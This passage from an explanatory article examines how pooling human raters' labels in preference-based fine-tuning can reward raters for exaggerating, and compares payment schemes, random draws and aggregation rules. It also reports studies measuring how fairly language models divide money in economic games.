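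The main drawback is the amount of data needed. The researchers' upper limit on how far the model can fall short of the best one has two parts. The first shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second is proportional to the number of raters divided by the square root of the number of labels per rater. If developers double the number of raters, they therefore need four times as many labels from each rater, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second part from growing. The real shortfall could be much smaller than this limit, but making a separate estimate for each rater still takes more than a handful of labels. The Moral Machine data, for example, contain only about 14 comparisons per person.

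The proof also assumes that developers can change the model's average level of each feature without affecting the others. This fails even for the ten raters above. If a rater's ideal is 0.4 and her dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, the value of a fairness weight w to her is

−(w − 0.4)² = −w² + 0.8w − 0.16

This is a weighted sum of two features, w and w², but no model can set their averages independently, so the guarantee doesn't apply. An ordinary median of the raters' reported ideals would still be strategyproof. If a question about fairness can be reduced to a single number, developers may do better to ask raters for that number.

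### Charging raters for their influence

Economists often deal with misreporting by charging people for the effect of their reports. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to groups that share the cost of training one model, such as departments in a company or hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and a score for every possible output. The provider then trains a model to maximise the groups' total score, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

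Without payments, a group can usually gain by misreporting its preferences. If it places some value on its least favourite output and prefers some outputs to others, it can always gain by scoring that output lower than it really values it. If the true score is already 0, the group can't go lower, but Sun and colleagues prove that it can still gain from a subtler misreport under a condition they consider very likely to hold.

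These groups gain by exaggerating no matter what the others report. They want as much as possible of the outputs they like, and the penalty for moving away from the original model always limits how far training shifts the model toward those outputs. A rater in the same position would overstate her preference for fairness even if she expected everyone else to be as fair-minded as she is, whereas a rater who exaggerates only to offset other raters would then report honestly.

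To give raters an incentive to report honestly, Sun and colleagues adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment. In its basic form, each person pays the amount that her report costs the others. Suppose three raters are choosing between a fair model and a selfish one. Anna would pay £3 to have the fair model, while Ben and Carla would each pay £2 to have the selfish one. If all three are honest, the selfish model wins by £4 to £3 and Anna pays nothing. If Anna claims that the fair model is worth £5 to her, it wins, but she has to pay the £4 that Ben and Carla lose. The fair model is worth only £3 to her, so she ends up £1 worse off than if she had told the truth.

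Honest people may have to pay too. Without Ben, the fair model would have won by £3 to £2, so his report costs the other two £1, and he owes £1. Carla owes £1 for the same reason. Such payments may suit hospitals that already share a bill, but people who label data for a living expect to receive money, and a company would probably have to take the payments out of a bonus. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes payments as often impractical.

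The scheme also assumes that everyone can put a price on the model's behaviour and would accept money in exchange for a worse model. A rater who objects to unfairness on principle might not. The payments also account only for the losses of people who submit reports, so if the model will divide money among millions of strangers, the payments leave out those strangers' losses.

Sun and colleagues show that honesty remains close to optimal when the provider measures the groups' preferences with some error. They also trained language models and confirmed that misreporting could be profitable and that their payments removed the advantage. The experiments did not test whether people would actually misreport.

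### Drawing one rater at random

A random draw is strategyproof without payments, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* explains why with a general result. A rule is strategyproof if and only if it gives each rater her favorite model from a menu that depends only on the other raters' reports. A random draw qualifies because a rater's report matters only if the computer draws her.

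The same paper shows that, instead of drawing a rater, developers can train a single model that has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as the draw. Ordinary pooled training produces such a model if raters make no random errors and all label the same mix of comparisons. Roughly, if 70% of raters prefer the equal split, the model chooses it 70% of the time, so a rater who simply prefers one of the options has nothing to gain by misreporting.

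This result is consistent with the proof that existing methods reward lying, because the two models choose outputs differently. In the example with outputs A and B, the model always chose the output with the highest total, so a small lie could change its choice completely. Here the model chooses outputs in proportion to the labels. Developers who train a model to always give its top-scoring answer can lose this protection against lying.

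The single model is also strategyproof only for raters who judge it by the average value of its choices. Such a rater wants the model to choose the equal split either always or never. But suppose a rater wants it to choose the equal split 40% of the time and expects the other nine to ask for 20%. If the developers train a single model that mixes all ten raters' wishes, her honest label gives her 22%, and she can counterbalance the others by asking for 100%, which raises the result to 28%. If the computer instead draws one rater and trains the model on that rater's labels alone, she gains nothing by asking for 100%, because if she is drawn, the model will always choose the equal split. So raters with a target in mind have a reason to be honest only if the draw actually happens.

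But an actual draw is risky. In the ten-rater example, the model's weight has a 20% chance of being 0.1 and a 20% chance of being 0.5. A draw can also miss a good compromise. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite output, worth 1 to her and nothing to anyone else, and another output is worth 0.99 to each of them. Whoever wins the draw chooses her own favourite, for a total value of 1, when the compromise would have had a total value of 9.9. Developers may also find it hard to defend a product whose values depend on a lottery.

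Voting on each decision avoids the lottery. The paper proves that this is also strategyproof, like a single majority vote between two outputs. But a model makes far too many decisions for people to vote on each one, so developers would have to predict most of the votes from labels.

### Five ways to combine the same ratings

These proofs are about incentives. They don't show whether raters actually misreport, or how much changing the aggregation rule matters when developers train models on real people's ratings. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the effect of the aggregation rule, though for toxicity rather than fairness.

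The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany and told them that their ratings would help train future language models. Each person rated five chatbot responses on topics related to gender, using five-point scales for toxicity and four other qualities. When several people rated the same response, they disagreed 85% of the time. The researchers then combined the toxicity ratings in five ways, used each version to train seven small and medium-sized models, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' outputs.

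| How the researchers combined the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each response | −0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Used only the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than a majority vote did. It also gave the models about three times as many examples, because each response had about three ratings. Requiring full agreement excluded about 85% of the responses, which may be the main reason it did so badly. Like a majority vote, averaging leaves one rating per response, but it worked almost as well as keeping them all, so the amount of data can't explain why majority voting did worse than averaging.

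The choice of raters mattered less than how their ratings were combined. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Switching from a majority vote to keeping every rating changed the toxicity score by 0.084, more than twice as much.

Methods that limit exaggeration can also make training less effective. Averaging the ratings or keeping every one lets each rater push the result further by giving a more extreme rating. A majority vote leaves less room for this, and using one rater's judgement leaves almost none, but these methods lost 35% and 40% of the reduction in toxicity, respectively. Ali and colleagues also found that five-point scales worked about 22% better than yes-or-no ratings, but they also give raters more room to exaggerate.

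Developers might face the same choice with fairness, but it would be harder to tell which method worked best. Everyone in this experiment could treat less toxicity as an improvement, whereas a model that divides money more equally is an improvement only if people want it to, and developers can't learn that from the labels if raters have exaggerated them. Ali and colleagues also didn't try a median, which might have kept more of the information in the ratings than a majority vote.

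### Are language models fairer than people?

If raters often overstated their preference for fairness, we might expect models trained on their labels to be fairer than people, and GPT-4o seems to be. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had the August 2024 version of the model play 50 sessions of ultimatum games, prisoner's dilemmas and trust games, and compared its choices with those of 112 people. They estimated β, the aversion to being ahead, at 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for the people. But GPT-4o's α, the aversion to being behind, was lower than the people's, at 0.035 compared with 0.16.

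In the ultimatum games, GPT-4o proposed an equal split 96% of the time, compared with 51% for people. Its behaviour also hardly changed when the payoffs did, which suggests a fixed habit of cooperation more than a trade-off between money and equality. Lu and colleagues warn that their estimates only summarise the model's choices and shouldn't be taken as its true preferences.

Newer models differ in how fair they are. Lu and colleagues also tested o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models trained for step-by-step reasoning, and both behaved almost entirely selfishly. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to make offers in the ultimatum game, with totals from $10 to $10,000. People typically offer slightly more than 40% of the total.

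| Model | Average offer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% |

Araujo and Uhlig estimate that Llama 3.3 offered another AI about 92% of $10 when it played for itself, but only about 20% when it advised a person. An average across the two roles would hide this difference. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training on human feedback may have made some models too generous, but they didn't test this.

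Estimates from dictator games look more like GPT-4o's. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most of the freely downloadable models they tested divided money close to equally, and that the models' estimated aversion to inequality was stronger than people's usually is. But the models became more selfish when the researchers presented the same decision as a currency exchange. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that Google's Gemma has a β of about 0.54, well above the human average of 0.337 in the meta-analysis that Fehr and Charness cite, and an α of about 0.45, almost the same as the human 0.434. That α is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that Gemma accepts any positive offer, since someone with that α would reject an offer of 2 out of 10.

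Such estimates may not predict how the same model behaves in other tasks. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three recent models 15 preference tests, ten established and five new, and had them play games about shared resources and collective risks. The preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict the models' choices in the games. A high β in a dictator game is therefore weak evidence that a model will be fair when it negotiates or allocates a budget.

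Even a large, stable gap between models and people wouldn't show that raters had misreported their preferences. Raters usually give up no money when they favour an equal split in their labels, so honest labels could produce a model with a β above the human average. Raters may also prefer polite and agreeable answers in general, and a model trained on those preferences might divide money generously even if no rater judged a division of money.

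Other parts of training could have the same effect. Training text includes decades of research on these games, and Cook and colleagues found that some models referred to that research in their reasoning. A model may offer half because it has learned that people do. Developers' written specifications and synthetic data may also favour fairness. The differences between OpenAI's models show how much can depend on training other than the raters' fairness labels, but outsiders can't tell which part was responsible without the companies' data.

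To measure how pooling affects a model, researchers would have to train two copies that differ only in their labels. One copy would learn from labels that raters gave when they controlled a model alone, and the other from labels that similar raters gave for a pool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is 0.2 before training, 0.5 after training on the private labels and 0.6 after training on the pooled ones. The pooled labels would have made the model much fairer, but only 0.1 of the 0.4 increase in β would be due to pooling. The other 0.3 would reflect what raters asked for in private. To find out how much of the 0.1 was counterbalancing, the researchers would still need to vary what raters expected of one another.
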